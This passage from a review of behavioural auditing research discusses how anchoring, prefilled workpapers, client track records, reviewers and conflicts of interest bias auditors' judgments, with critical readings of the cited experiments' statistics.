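The researchers moved some of the loan balances from one quarter to another, which changed the result of the crude test without changing the method or the underlying yearly data. For some seniors, the expectation came within $146,200 of the client's figure, so the test found nothing material. For the others, the gap was $792,300. All the seniors then rated the strength of the evidence from 1 to 7.

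The seniors whose test agreed with the client gave it 3.9 on average, and those whose test disagreed gave it 2.9. The first group put the chance of a material error at 11 percent, and the second put it at 41 percent.

Next, all the seniors repeated the work with quarterly figures for each type of loan. This better test pointed to a material error in every case. When they rated the crude test again, the two groups gave it 2.7 and 2.8. Those who had received the unwelcome result had therefore judged it about right from the start, while the others had overrated it.

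Glover and colleagues checked whether the seniors had lowered their ratings only because the second test contradicted the first. In another group, both tests agreed with the client, and the seniors still lowered their rating of the crude test, from 3.7 to 3.1. Seeing a more detailed test apparently reminded them of the crude one's flaws.

Defending the higher rating on the grounds that material errors are rare would be circular. The argument is that the client's figure is probably right, so a test that agrees with it is more likely to be a good test. But the auditor would then be grading the test by her trust in the client, which the test is supposed to check.

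It is less clear why the seniors overlooked the weakness. When Glover and colleagues asked 68 similar auditors whether they would rather find a significant difference or none, 56 preferred none, mainly because it meant less work. So the seniors may have judged the test generously because they wanted to be finished. Or they may have found what they expected and seen no reason to look harder. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

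In a second experiment, 84 other seniors received only the version in which the crude test agreed with the client. Before doing the calculation, half of them had to list at least one weakness of the same test as the audit team had used it the year before. They rated the evidence 3.3, and those who made no list rated it 4.1. The same request had no significant effect on 90 graduate students, who rated the evidence 2.8 with the list and 2.9 without it.

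Glover and colleagues conclude that the prompt works by reminding auditors of something they already know, and the students did not know enough for it to help. The students' ratings started low, which left less room for a fall, but there was still some room because they cut their rating to 1.8 after seeing the better test. Listing weaknesses beforehand takes little effort and seems worth doing, provided that the person making the list understands the test. It probably doesn't remove the whole effect, since 3.3 is still higher than the ratings seniors gave in the first experiment after seeing a better test.

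### Forms filled in with last year's answers

The prepared answer sometimes comes from the auditor's own firm. Audit teams rate a long list of risks each year to decide how much testing to do, and many firms give them a workpaper with last year's ratings and evidence already filled in. Last year's conclusions carry over unless the auditor changes them.

In *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy*, Bonner and Majors (2025) gave 111 junior auditors facts about a client and asked them to rate 19 risks. Eight of the risks had risen since the previous year, six had fallen and five had not changed. Some participants received a prefilled workpaper and others a blank one, but all of them could consult last year's workpaper in a separate file, so both groups had the same information.

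The researchers also told half of each group that the firm's leaders wanted them to get the direction of any change right and not to worry about the exact rating. The instruction explained that raising a rating when a risk has increased makes the team more likely to catch errors, and lowering one when a risk has decreased saves time.

| Average number of correct ratings in Bonner and Majors | Prefilled | Blank | Prefilled, with instruction | Blank, with instruction |
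|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 risks that had changed | 7.39 | 9.82 | 9.26 | 10.11 |
| 5 risks that had not changed | 4.57 | 3.14 | 4.48 | 3.89 |
| All 19 risks | 11.96 | 12.96 | 13.74 | 14.00 |

Without the instruction, auditors with prefilled workpapers caught about half of the changes, while those with blank ones caught 70 percent. But prefilling helped when a risk had not changed, because the old rating was still correct. At these success rates, blank workpapers produce more correct ratings only if more than about 62 percent of the risks have changed. In the experiment, 74 percent had changed, which seems high for one year at an ordinary company.

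Prefilling can still do harm when a client is stable. If the auditor misses a risk that has increased, the team may test too little and overlook a material misstatement, which is worse than the hours mostly wasted by needlessly raising a rating. Firms also have a reason to keep prefilled forms, since the forms make work more consistent from one audit to the next.

With the instruction, auditors using the prefilled form caught nearly as many changes as those who worked from a blank one. The evidence that the instruction offset the effect of prefilling is borderline, with a p-value of 0.063 on a one-tailed test. The instruction also pointed participants to the direction of each change, which the researchers were going to score. This hint probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because auditors with blank workpapers received it too and hardly improved on the changed risks.

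Simpler warnings had already failed in the 2018 experiment that first found the effect. Bonner, Majors and Ritter reminded auditors that information from earlier audits was not enough and told them to be sceptical, but neither this reminder nor a version with an example from the task helped. Bonner and Majors think auditors keep the old rating partly because they assume the firm finds it acceptable, and partly because choosing a new one takes effort. They also suspected that auditors would regret wrongly changing a rating more than wrongly keeping one, but their measures of regret did not support this. The newer instruction made clear what the firm wanted and made the work easier, which may be why it worked better than a general call for scepticism.

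### A client with a good record

PCAOB standards require auditors to compare management's past estimates with actual outcomes, since a history of optimistic errors may reveal bias. In a recent manuscript, *The Impact of Prior Estimate Accuracy and Evidence Strength on Auditors' Scrutiny*, Bhattacharjee, Moreno and Wright examined whether this review affects judgments it shouldn't.

Sixty-three audit seniors assessed the discount rate for an investment in a young medical company with no market price. The client wanted 11 percent, which would give a high value, and supported it with three comparison companies. The company most similar to the investment used 14.5 percent, the next most similar used 10.5 percent, and the least similar used 9 percent. Some seniors learned that the client had valued other investments of this kind accurately, and the rest learned that it had been forced to mark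 them down.

The seniors planned more scrutiny for the client with the bad record, choosing 6.57 on a nine-point scale where 5 meant the typical amount, compared with 5.33 for the client with the good record. Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider this difference appropriate. However, the seniors also thought the least similar company was a more reasonable comparison when the client had a good record, although they could see how poorly it matched. They chose an average discount rate of 12.38 percent for the client with the good record, which meant a gain on the investment of about $6.7 million. For the other client they chose 14.03 percent, which meant a gain of about $3.7 million.

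The seniors may have been right to use the track record, because management that has been accurate before is more likely to have chosen its comparison companies honestly. But past accuracy cannot make an unsuitable company a suitable comparison. Ten audit partners who assessed the investment without any history all chose a discount rate of at least 14 percent. After learning the client's record, all ten said it did not change their view of the comparison companies, and only one changed the discount rate. In a second experiment, with 62 auditors, the record concerned a single old estimate of unsaleable inventory, which has very little to do with the value of a medical company. The auditors still chose an average rate of 12.39 percent when that estimate had been accurate and 13.53 percent when it had been inaccurate.

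Like the partners, ten seniors who did the same exercise were not swayed by the client's record. Bhattacharjee and colleagues infer that a client's record influences auditors unconsciously and loses its influence once they think about it directly. The order of the tasks may be a simpler explanation. The partners and these ten seniors assessed the investment before they heard about the client's record, whereas the seniors in the main experiment knew the record from the start. People who have just committed to 15 percent have a reason to stand by it. If the order is what mattered, an audit team could have one person review the client's past estimates and another judge the current evidence before hearing the result of that review.

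### Does a second reader help?

Frank and Hoffman (2015) tested whether review by a more senior auditor corrects biased work. In *How Audit Reviewers Respond to an Audit Preparer's Affective Bias*, they asked experienced auditors to review a subordinate's conclusion. The details come from the American Accounting Association's *Audit reviews aren't as effective as generally thought*.

The 119 managers and senior managers averaged more than nine years' experience. They read about an electronics manufacturer whose competitor had developed a possibly better product that would sell for about 20 percent less, which threatened the value of the manufacturer's inventory. Half saw a subordinate's conclusion that the inventory needed no write-down (a reduction in its recorded value), which favoured the client. The other half saw a recommendation to write it down by $1.2 million.

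Some reviewers also learned how the subordinate felt about the client's controller, who runs its accounting. Those reviewing the favourable conclusion heard that the subordinate had worked with the controller elsewhere and really liked him. Those reviewing the unfavourable conclusion heard that the subordinate found him arrogant and unpleasant. The reviewers then gave their own figures.

| Average write-down in Frank and Hoffman | Reviewer told nothing about feelings | Reviewer told of the subordinate's feelings |
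|---|---|---|
| Subordinate recommended no write-down | $119,200 | $42,000 (liked the controller) |
| Subordinate recommended $1.2 million | $183,103 | $357,333 (disliked the controller) |

Reviewers who knew nothing about the subordinate's feelings were not influenced much by the subordinate's recommendation. The recommendations they saw were $1.2 million apart, but their own figures differed by only about $64,000, or 5 percent of that gap, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among reviewers who knew about the feelings, the difference was about $315,000, or 26 percent of the gap. Knowing about the feelings should have made reviewers more suspicious of the subordinate's conclusion, but it seems to have brought them closer to it.

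Reviewers probably understood the danger. In a supplementary study of 40 experienced auditors, 38 thought there was some chance that a subordinate's feelings about a controller would bias the subordinate's judgment, and 27 put the chance at 50 percent or more. Frank and Hoffman suggest an "ironic rebound", in which people who try to ignore something keep it in mind by checking that they are ignoring it. They also think that reviewers may pick up the subordinate's liking or dislike. Another possibility is that reviewers treated the remarks as evidence about the controller. The researchers tried to prevent this by setting the earlier relationship at a different company, but a manager might reasonably suppose that a controller who was arrogant at one company would be arrogant at another.

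The uninformed reviewers resisted the prepared conclusion far better than the seniors in Pike and colleagues' experiment resisted the client's figure. One likely reason is that the researchers gave every reviewer the same background facts, including those about the competitor, whatever the subordinate had concluded. In a real audit, the subordinate decides what goes into the file. Glover and colleagues note that the Public Oversight Board found the weak tests in actual audit files, so the firms' ordinary reviews had evidently not removed them. A manager reviewing the work on the garden centres would see a document behind every number and an appraiser's report that agreed, but no mention of the new competitor.

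## Do auditors reason toward the answer the client prefers, and do they know it?

The auditor of the garden centres could have missed the new competitor without wanting to please anyone. But if she did want the client's figure to be right, because a write-down could lose her firm the account, would that change how she read the evidence, and would she notice? Glover and colleagues' experiment did not settle this, because the seniors who overrated a weak test may have wanted it to agree with the client or only expected it to.

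The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the standard account of motivated reasoning in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She distinguished wanting an accurate answer from wanting a particular one, and argued that people who want a particular answer still try to be rational. Their wish influences which facts and rules they bring to mind and how strictly they weigh the evidence, but they accept the conclusion only if they can make a case for it that might persuade a neutral observer.

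Moore and Loewenstein (2004), in *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest*, quote the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, who says that people ask "Can I believe it?" when they want to believe something and "Must I believe it?" when they don't. An auditor who hopes the retailer will lose only 2 percent of its unpaid bills asks whether the evidence permits that estimate, and one good year may be enough. But she asks whether the evidence forces her to accept 5 percent, and it rarely will, because nobody can observe future defaults.

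Kunda argues that people reach the conclusions they want only when they can find reasons that seem to justify them. An auditor has little room to do this with the interest on a bank loan, because the bank can confirm the amount. If Kunda is right, motivated reasoning should most affect accounting estimates and decisions that depend on vaguely worded rules.

### Reading the rule to fit the answer

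Hackenbrack and Nelson (1996), in *Auditors' Incentives and Their Application of Financial Accounting Standards*, asked experienced auditors to decide whether a client could use an aggressive reporting method. The right method depended on whether the client's amount could be "reasonably estimated", a vague phrase from the accounting standard.

The researchers varied the engagement risk, which is the risk that the audit firm will be harmed by taking on the client, for instance through a lawsuit. They also varied the standard, so that deciding the amount could be reasonably estimated would justify the aggressive method for some auditors and the conservative method for others. A standard of the first kind might let the retailer record its December sales at once if it can reasonably estimate how many goods will be returned, which raises profit. One of the second kind might make it record a loss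 as soon as it can reasonably estimate what a lawsuit will cost, which lowers profit.

Hackenbrack and Nelson found that auditors facing moderate engagement risk allowed the aggressive method and interpreted the standard aggressively to justify it, while those facing high risk required the conservative method and interpreted the standard conservatively. Their reading of "reasonable estimate" changed with the standard to support the answer they had reason to prefer. If some auditors were just stricter than others about what the phrase means, they would have read it the same way under both standards.

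The high risk does not seem to have made the auditors more objective. They still read the standard to suit themselves, but now they preferred a different answer. Shareholders may prefer an auditor who errs on the side of caution, but understated profit also hurts investors who sell too cheaply because of it.

The results don't show whether the auditors believed their own interpretations, because we would expect the same pattern either way. They might have reasoned their way to a sincere view, or they might have chosen the method that was safer for their firm and then written down whatever supported it.

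A preferred answer can also come from inside the audit firm. Wilks (2002), in *Predecisional Distortion of Evidence as a Consequence of Real-Time Audit Review*, found that auditors who knew a superior's view distorted their assessment of the evidence toward it. This is a problem for review because a partner may mistake a subordinate's agreement for independent support when her own view influenced it.

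Kadous, Kennedy and Peecher (2003), in *The Effect of Quality Assessment and Directional Goal Commitment*, examined the safeguard of asking auditors to assess the quality of the client's accounting methods. This assessment can make an auditor more committed to the answer she already prefers, because she can use it to gather reasons for that answer. Glover and colleagues' prompt, which reduced seniors' trust in a weak test, left less room for this because it asked specifically for weaknesses.

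More recent work suggests that the problem lies partly in which evidence auditors consider. Zhou (2018) reminded auditors of what they find rewarding in the work itself (*Mitigating the Influence of Motivated Reasoning on Auditor Judgment*, a manuscript since revised). The auditors then considered more evidence against the conclusion their incentives favoured, and the incentives influenced their judgments less. This fits sincere bias somewhat better than a deliberate choice to please the client, because an auditor who had made that choice would have little reason to change her mind after such a reminder.

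### The case for unconscious bias

Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore have long argued that most biased auditors think they are being fair. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues wrote in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006) that intentional corruption is probably the exception and unconscious bias is far more common.

Much of their evidence comes from general psychology. For example, people on opposite sides of a dispute favour the evidence for their own side even when both sides have the same information. People are also more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. This is relevant to auditors because they mostly approve or reject accounts that the client has written.

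Moore and Loewenstein argue that good intentions would fail because self-interest tends to work through automatic thinking, which is fast and effortless, while professional duty usually takes controlled thinking, which is slow and deliberate. To illustrate how the two compete, they cite an experiment in which people memorised a number and then chose between cake and fruit salad. People remembering seven digits were much more likely to choose the cake than those remembering two.

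Auditing a balance sheet is very different from choosing a cake, because auditors have weeks to think and have to write down their reasons. More time could help them notice a bias, though it would also help them build a better case for the answer they want.

Auditors' own assurances are also weak evidence. Gary Shamis, who chaired a committee of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, told the SEC in 2000, "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being". An unbiased auditor could say this, but so could one who was lying or hadn't noticed their own bias.

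### The case for deliberate response

Economists have usually treated independence as a choice. In their models, the auditor knows about a misstatement and decides whether to report it after weighing what she might lose either way. Nelson (2010), in *A Review of Experimental and Archival Conflicts-of-Interest Research in Auditing*, likewise starts from auditors who weigh their incentives. A simple version of the choice is that the audit firm gains by waiving a correction if:

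*q* × *V* > *p* × *L*

Here *q* is how much insisting on the correction raises the firm's chance of losing the client, and *V* is the client's value to the firm. *p* is the chance that waiving the correction leads to a lawsuit or scandal, and *L* is what the lawsuit or scandal would cost the firm.

Suppose insisting on the retailer's $900,000 correction makes the firm 20 percentage points more likely to lose a client worth $2 million in future profit. Waiving the correction is then worth $400,000. If waiving it also carries a 1 percent chance of a $50 million loss, the expected cost is $500,000, and the firm should insist. If the client were worth $3 million, waiving the correction would be worth $600,000, more than its expected cost, and the firm should do it.

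This account makes the testable predictions that heavier penalties should make auditors stricter and more valuable clients should make them more lenient. Some economists have also argued that large audit firms should resist pressure better because they depend less on any one client. However, Moore and colleagues describe the evidence on firm size as inconclusive.

The partner in charge of the audit may face a different trade-off. If she bears half the harm from losing the retailer but only 5 percent of the cost of a lawsuit, waiving the correction gains her $200,000 and costs her $25,000. The 2006 article makes a similar point, that a firm may have every reason to want honest reports while an individual auditor's career depends on keeping the client happy.

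The paper also questions whether auditors weigh the two sides correctly. People who must choose between a certain loss and a gamble on a bigger one tend to gamble, so an auditor might risk the lawsuit even when the expected loss from doing so is larger. But she would be making that bad decision knowingly, and her judgment of the accounts could still be accurate. This argument gives more reason to doubt that penalties work than to believe that auditors are unconsciously biased.

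Nelson (2006) replied in the same journal, in *Ameliorating conflicts of interest in auditing*, that the 2006 article gave too little weight to how the recent American reforms had changed the incentives of clients as well as auditors. Auditors can only let a misstatement through if the client has made one. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act made chief executives and finance chiefs personally liable for inaccuracies in the accounts. If that halved the number of misstatements, auditors would let half as many through even if they were as biased as before. Nelson's reply can therefore be right even if all the bias is unconscious.

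Nelson also called for more research. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was riskier than reform, and that the industry had exploited arguments like his to defend the existing system. They may be right about the politics, but neither point bears on whether auditors know they are biased.

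### Can colleagues counteract the bias?

MIT Sloan Management Review had published the claim that psychology made it impossible for auditors to be independent. Ronald King, of Washington University, suspected that this claim overlooked auditors' ties to their own colleagues. In *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game* (King 2000, published in a journal in 2002), he had 44 pairs of business students play a game in which one student managed money and the other monitored it.

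In each round, the manager decided whether to steal 48, 70 or 88 percent of an investor's money. At the same time, the auditor chose which of the three to expect. An auditor who expected more theft ran a more expensive audit that was more likely to catch it. If the audit failed to catch the manager, the auditor might have to pay damages, which were higher the more the manager had stolen. Auditors therefore did best when they expected what the manager did. They didn't learn the managers' choices until they had played 18 or 19 rounds.

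In half of the pairs, the manager could try to win the auditor's trust. These pairs first played five rounds for a flat fee, so managers could behave well without losing money, and the auditors then saw the managers' choices. Before each round, the managers could also send a non-binding promise to steal the least.

King also put half of the auditors into groups. They put on name tags, picked a team name and worked through a quiz together. He told them he would post the name of whoever had the highest damages.

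| Share of choices in King's game | Auditor expected the least theft | Manager stole the least | Manager stole the most |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages, no group | 42% | 24% | 46% |
| Messages only | 68% | 24% | 62% |
| Group only | 31% | 41% | 34% |
| Messages and group | 48% | 25% | 51% |

The friendly messages raised trust from 42 to 68 percent, and the managers took advantage of it, so trusting them lost the auditors points. Given what these managers did, an auditor who always expected the least theft would have averaged about 4.3 points a round, compared with 6.3 for one who always expected the middle amount. When the auditors also belonged to a group, trust was only 48 percent. King concludes that group pressure neutralised the bias, and that independence is therefore not impossible.

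But King defined bias as any trust above the 42 percent in the plain version of the game, where auditors were already too trusting. With messages and a group, auditors still expected the least theft about twice as often as managers chose it. With a group and no messages, they were too suspicious, expecting the most theft in 49 percent of rounds while managers committed it in 34 percent. King had threatened to name the auditor with the highest damages but not the one who spent the most on needless audits. Like the high engagement risk in Hackenbrack and Nelson's experiment, the threat seems to have made people more cautious without making them more accurate.

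The game may also not have produced motivated reasoning at all, since a student who believes a friendly message may just be gullible. King recorded what the auditors chose but did not separately measure what they privately believed, so the game is better evidence against the "impossible" claim than against the "unconscious" one. The percentages come from about 200 choices by only eleven pairs in each version. When King treated each student as a single observation, the pattern was the same but the statistical significance was weaker.

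Group loyalty could also strengthen auditors' bias toward the client in a real firm. According to Moore and Loewenstein, shortly before the energy company Enron collapsed, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was preparing an advertising campaign that used Enron as the example of a new "integrated audit" approach. An auditor at Andersen who wanted her colleagues' approval might well have gone easy on Enron.

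### Working for the company or for an investor

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tried to measure the bias more directly in three experiments. Only the first used professional auditors. The researchers recruited 139 auditors, with an average of five years' experience, from one of the four largest firms. Nine later withdrew their answers, which left 130.

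Each auditor read five cases where the accounting rules gave no clear answer. In one, a company paid $200 million for a football team that lost about $5 million a year and owed $12 million more than it owned. The company recorded the $212 million difference between the price and the team's net worth as an asset called goodwill, although some of its directors doubted that the team would ever bring in income. Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half read that they were working for an investor considering putting money into the company. They all then said whether they accepted the company's accounting and what they thought the right figures were.

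Auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29 percent of the time, and those working for the investor approved it 21 percent of the time (p = 0.037). Over five cases, that is a difference of about 0.4 approvals per auditor. Individual approval rates varied widely, with standard deviations of 24 and 19 percentage points, so whom an auditor worked for would be a weak predictor of her decisions.

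The auditors' own figures are closer to a measure of what they believed, since no client would see them. Auditors working for the company gave more favourable figures, by 0.17 on a standardised scale, but the evidence for this is doubtful. Moore and colleagues report an F-statistic of 4.07, which measures the difference between the groups against the variation within them, and a p-value of 0.081, but the two don't match. With 125 degrees of freedom, an F of 4.07 gives a p-value of about 0.046, which is significant at the usual 0.05 level. The averages and standard deviations they print give a p-value of about 0.07.

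The F statistic and p-value are also mismatched in the journal's PDF, so the web version didn't introduce the error. An F of about 3.1 would fit the p-value, so someone may have mistyped a digit. Moore and colleagues treat the result as not significant, which is the safer reading. These experiments therefore provide only borderline evidence that working for the company changed what professional auditors believed.

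The instructions changed the auditor's task as well as the employer. In most of the investor versions, the auditors were also supposed to recommend whether the company was a good investment, and someone advising a buyer could reasonably be stricter than the accounting rules require. In one case, the company wrote off $540 million of customer lists at once instead of over six years, which lowered its profit for the year, so an auditor who approved the write-off was agreeing with the client but not making it look better.

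Every participant worked for either the company or the investor, so the experiment also can't show whether the company's auditors were too lenient, the investor's were too strict, or both.

Other circumstances probably made the effect smaller. The participants had to sign a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". They had also recently left Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and several worried about how its fate would reflect on them. Nobody asked them to justify their answers or to meet a client. Moore and colleagues find it striking that there was any effect, which seems reasonable. However, auditors who had just lived through a scandal might also have been trying hard to act as each role required.

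Half of the auditors gave their own figures before deciding on the company's accounting, and half gave them afterwards. The order made no significant difference, although Pike and colleagues' experiment suggested that the second group might stay closer to the company. These cases were mostly about which rule to apply, and a number probably affects that decision less than it affects an estimate of gross profit.

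### Paid to be accurate

In a real audit, the client pays the auditor and also has a personal relationship with them. To separate the effects of the two, Moore and colleagues ran two more experiments with members of the public, mostly in their early twenties, recruited around two universities in Pittsburgh. Each experiment had 112 participants in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Each group negotiated the sale of E-Settle, a company that settled disputes online, and all four members had the same information about it.

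The buyer and the seller each wrote down what they thought E-Settle was worth. Each agent then endorsed their client's valuation or suggested a different one, and advised on the price. Finally, each agent gave a valuation that only the researchers would see. The researchers told the agents to be as impartial as they could, and paid them an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of $14 million, the value that eight professors of accounting and finance had given.

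In one experiment, the researchers varied the agents' pay. Some received a flat $9. Others received $3 plus 50 cents for every $1 million by which the price favoured their side, and the rest received $3 plus up to $10 that the buyer or seller could award afterwards as "future business". In the other, every agent received the flat fee, but the researchers varied how well the agents knew the person they worked for. Some never met that person, some sat beside them and only exchanged paperwork, and some spent a few minutes chatting with them about their home towns and hobbies first.

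| Agents' private valuations in Moore and colleagues | Experiment on pay | Experiment on acquaintance |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers' agents, average | $17.6 million | $16.5 million |
| Buyers' agents, average | $9.8 million | $11.3 million |
| Difference | $7.8 million | $5.2 million |
| Sellers' agents' estimate of their own bias | $0.89 million too high | $1.14 million too high |
| Buyers' agents' estimate of their own bias | $0.13 million too low | $0.61 million too low |

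The agents' private valuations differed greatly by which side they worked for, even though they were paid only for accuracy. If the agents had known the unbiased answer and merely told their employers something else, the two groups' private valuations should have been about the same.

The report of the pay experiment contains other inconsistent numbers. It gives the sellers' agents' valuations as $2.9 million above the experts', but the difference between the agents' $17.6 million and the experts' $14 million is $3.6 million. It also gives degrees of freedom that are impossible with 56 agents. These are probably slips, and the main result still holds, because recalculating the F-statistic from the printed averages and standard deviations gives nearly the published value of about 20.

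The meaning of the result is less certain, because agents had seen their employer's valuation before they gave their own. Sellers had valued E-Settle at $21.4 million on average and buyers at $12.3 million, so the agents may have anchored on these figures as audit seniors anchored on a client's gross profit. The difference between the two groups of agents remained significant when Moore and colleagues controlled for the employers' valuations. Anchoring therefore probably explains some of the difference but not all of it, though a statistical control is weaker evidence than an experiment in which the agents see no figure.

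The agents had also already given advice for one side, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may have wanted their private answers to match it. They reply that working auditors would feel this pressure more strongly, and that people tend to come to believe what they have said. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't distinguish an agent who has come to believe her advice from one who doesn't want to contradict herself for $3.

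### Did the agents know?

The agents were partly aware of their bias. When Moore and colleagues asked how much their role had biased their private valuations, the agents in the pay experiment chose an average of 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 10. But they greatly underestimated the effect in dollars. Together, the two sides admitted to about $1.0 million of the $7.8 million gap between their valuations, or 13 percent. In the acquaintance experiment, they admitted to about a third of the gap.

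So telling people to correct for their own bias would have done little. If every agent in the pay experiment had subtracted the bias they reported, the sellers' agents would still have averaged about $16.7 million and the buyers' agents about $10 million.

It is a little odd that agents who were paid for accuracy would hand in a valuation they thought was $890,000 too high. Perhaps they didn't bother to correct it because they only had to be within $3 million. Or perhaps they gave the question little thought until the researchers asked, in which case their answers are guesses made afterwards rather than a record of what they knew at the time.

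Moore and colleagues also offered the agents a bet, and take the results as a sign that the agents couldn't judge their own accuracy. An agent who accepted would earn $6 instead of $3, but only if her valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts', half the original range. In the acquaintance experiment, 57 percent accepted and only 25 percent were close enough. But accepting was sensible for almost anyone, because it doubled the prize and at worst halved the chance of winning, as long as the agent thought values near her own estimate were at least as likely as those further away. The results are therefore weak evidence of what the agents knew.

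### Did money or friendship matter?

Neither how the researchers paid the agents nor how well the agents knew their employers significantly affected the private valuations. Moore and colleagues infer from the pay experiment that being accountable to one side influences people's beliefs more than money does. Consistent with this, auditors in an earlier experiment they cite were more likely to issue a favourable report if they felt accountable to the client than if they felt accountable to others in their own firm.

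But their experiments were too small to rule out sizeable effects of money or friendship. Each had 56 agents spread over six combinations of side and condition, or about nine in each. Given how much the valuations varied, the gap between sellers' and buyers' agents would have had to differ by about $8 million between two pay schemes for the difference to be statistically significant. The average gap was $7.8 million, so the researchers might have missed the effect of a pay scheme that doubled the bias.

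The acquaintance experiment provides weak evidence of this. Agents who never met their employers were biased by $1.39 million on average, and agents who chatted with theirs for a few minutes were biased by $3.52 million, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.11). Such a short chat is also a poor proxy for years of working with the same finance director.

Moore and colleagues report that pay affected what agents told their employers. Only 17 percent of the agents who hoped for future business endorsed their employer's valuation outright, compared with about half of the others. Most of those who gave a direction for their revisions told the employer to ask for more or offer less, perhaps to look useful. The published test of this effect also has a problem, because a chi-squared value of 4.89 with two degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.09, not below 0.05 as they state. So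 both parts of their conclusion, that money changes public advice and that it leaves private belief alone, have weak support.

### What neither account explains alone

The agents with a flat fee are the hardest to explain on purely economic grounds, because they gained nothing by favouring their employers and could lose $3 by it. In the acquaintance experiment, this was true of every agent. An economist could answer that $3 is too little to make anyone think hard, and that an auditor facing a lawsuit would take more care. Moore and colleagues admit that nobody in these experiments could be punished for getting it wrong. But a small reward for accuracy would explain only why the valuations were careless, not why sellers' agents were mostly wrong in one direction and buyers' agents in the other.

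Unconscious bias does not easily explain some of the best-known scandals. Arthur Andersen had an internal group of experts, the Professional Standards Group, to hold its auditors to high standards. According to the 2006 article by Moore and colleagues, the firm's leaders overruled the group's recommendations on Enron. The leaders may have sincerely disagreed, but they must have known that the group objected. The same article mentions Waste Management, another Andersen client, as a case where evidence of knowing misconduct did come to light.

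Hackenbrack and Nelson's experiment fits both accounts, but it counts against the stronger claim that penalties can't influence unconscious bias. When the auditors faced high engagement risk, both their decisions and their reading of the standard changed direction. If they were sincere, fear of the consequences had influenced what they believed. However, the researchers made the risk explicit in the case, whereas in an actual audit the pressure from the client is immediate and any lawsuit is years away.

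The two accounts can also describe the same auditor at different times. In their 2006 article, Moore and colleagues imagine an auditor who lets a client keep a treatment that is barely permissible. The next year, the client goes slightly too far, and she overlooks it because objecting would mean questioning her earlier decision. In the third year, she approves something that clearly breaks the rules, hoping the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, she and the client are hiding what they have done. Moore and colleagues present this as a hypothesis about how Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts, and have no record of any auditor's thoughts from year to year. If the hypothesis is right, proof of a deliberate cover-up in the fourth year reveals very little about whether the auditor knew she was biased in the first year.

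## What do client relationships and pressure do to an auditor's findings?

An auditor who reads the evidence correctly can still approve the wrong figure, because the accounts change only if the client agrees. In the earlier example of the retailer's unpaid bills, the auditor was sure that 5 percent was lost but gave way after an unpleasant meeting with the finance director. Her relationship with the client can also matter much earlier, when she is deciding whether to ask for a document.

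### Questions that junior auditors don't ask

Auditors in their early twenties gather much of the evidence in an audit by questioning managers who are older and know the business far better. Bennett and Hatfield (2013), in *The Effect of the Social Mismatch between Staff Auditors and Client Management*, surveyed junior auditors about this and then ran an experiment. According to *Research Insights*, a summary from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), every auditor surveyed had sat in a meeting where the client's manager seemed to be getting annoyed at the interruption.

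The participants in the experiment were graduate students who had worked in public accounting for at least one busy season. They had to resolve differences between a client's records and what its customers had confirmed. An accounting professional played the client's controller, who had information they might need, and they could choose to go and ask for it. When the controller was similar to them in age and experience, 83 percent of participants went to ask, compared with 35 percent when the controller was older and more experienced.

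In a third version, the older controller also tried to undermine their confidence, for instance by wondering aloud why anyone would ask such a simple question. This made no difference, so apparently a senior controller can discourage people without being rude.

When students could send an email instead of meeting face to face, 69 percent asked, so many of those who avoided meeting the older controller probably did have a question. Greater trust in the older controller's records therefore probably doesn't fully explain why they stayed away. Email also takes less effort than a meeting, which may explain part of the increase, though most students were willing to meet a controller of their own age.

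The students who avoided the controller collected less evidence and reached worse conclusions. Their workpapers were often vague, which would make it hard for a reviewer to notice that anything was missing. This is a different problem from softening a finding, because nobody has made the finding yet. The percentages may not apply to working auditors, who have a supervisor waiting for an answer. That could push them to ask the controller, or make them more eager to finish.

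### Identifying with the client

Auditors can also come to see the client's interests as partly their own, and their firms may encourage this. Many firms have adopted customer relationship management, a style of marketing meant to keep customers close and satisfied. In Smith Business Insight's *Client Confusion*, the accounting professor Steven Salterio says the "trick" underlying this approach is identification with the customer. Identifying with the client suits lawyers, who are supposed to take the client's side, but an auditor's client may have a reason to lie to the auditor.

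*The Effects of Auditor Affinity for Client and Perceived Client Pressure* (Koch and Salterio, 2017) tested whether this kind of affinity changes what auditors ask the client to correct. According to Smith School of Business' *Auditor's Dilemma*, the main study had 144 German auditors with at least four years' experience of signing audit opinions. Each read a version of a case whose problems ranged from outright errors to difficult judgment calls. The researchers encouraged them to take either the client's perspective or their own firm's, and used an established attitude scale to measure their affinity for the client. Auditors with greater affinity proposed smaller adjustments.

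An earlier draft, *Effects of Client Pressure and Audit Firm Management Control Systems* (Salterio and Koch, 2015), reports that affinity rose and auditors proposed smaller adjustments both when the client's managers stressed the interests they shared with the auditor and when the audit firm's management systems drew attention to client service. This makes it more likely that affinity helped cause the smaller adjustments. Still, the researchers could influence and measure affinity but not set it, and an auditor who already found the accounts acceptable might have felt warmer toward the managers who prepared them.

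Affinity may matter most when the evidence is unclear. In the experiment in *Prompting the Benefit of the Doubt* (2017), when the evidence left some uncertainty, the adjustments participants required depended on their social bonds with the person reporting the figures. Moore and colleagues found no significant effect of a few minutes' acquaintance, but their experiment was too small to rule one out.

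Identification with the profession seems to have the opposite effect. *An Investigation of Auditors' Judgments when Companies Release Earnings before Audit Completion* (Bhaskar, Hopkins and Schroeder, 2018) cites Bamber and Iyer (2007) and Bauer (2015) as finding that auditors who identify more with the profession's norms and values are less likely to give in to clients and more likely to judge objectively. Bamber and Iyer's auditors averaged 3.71 across five questions answered on a five-point scale, so most evidently feel some loyalty to the profession, but they can also feel loyal to a client.

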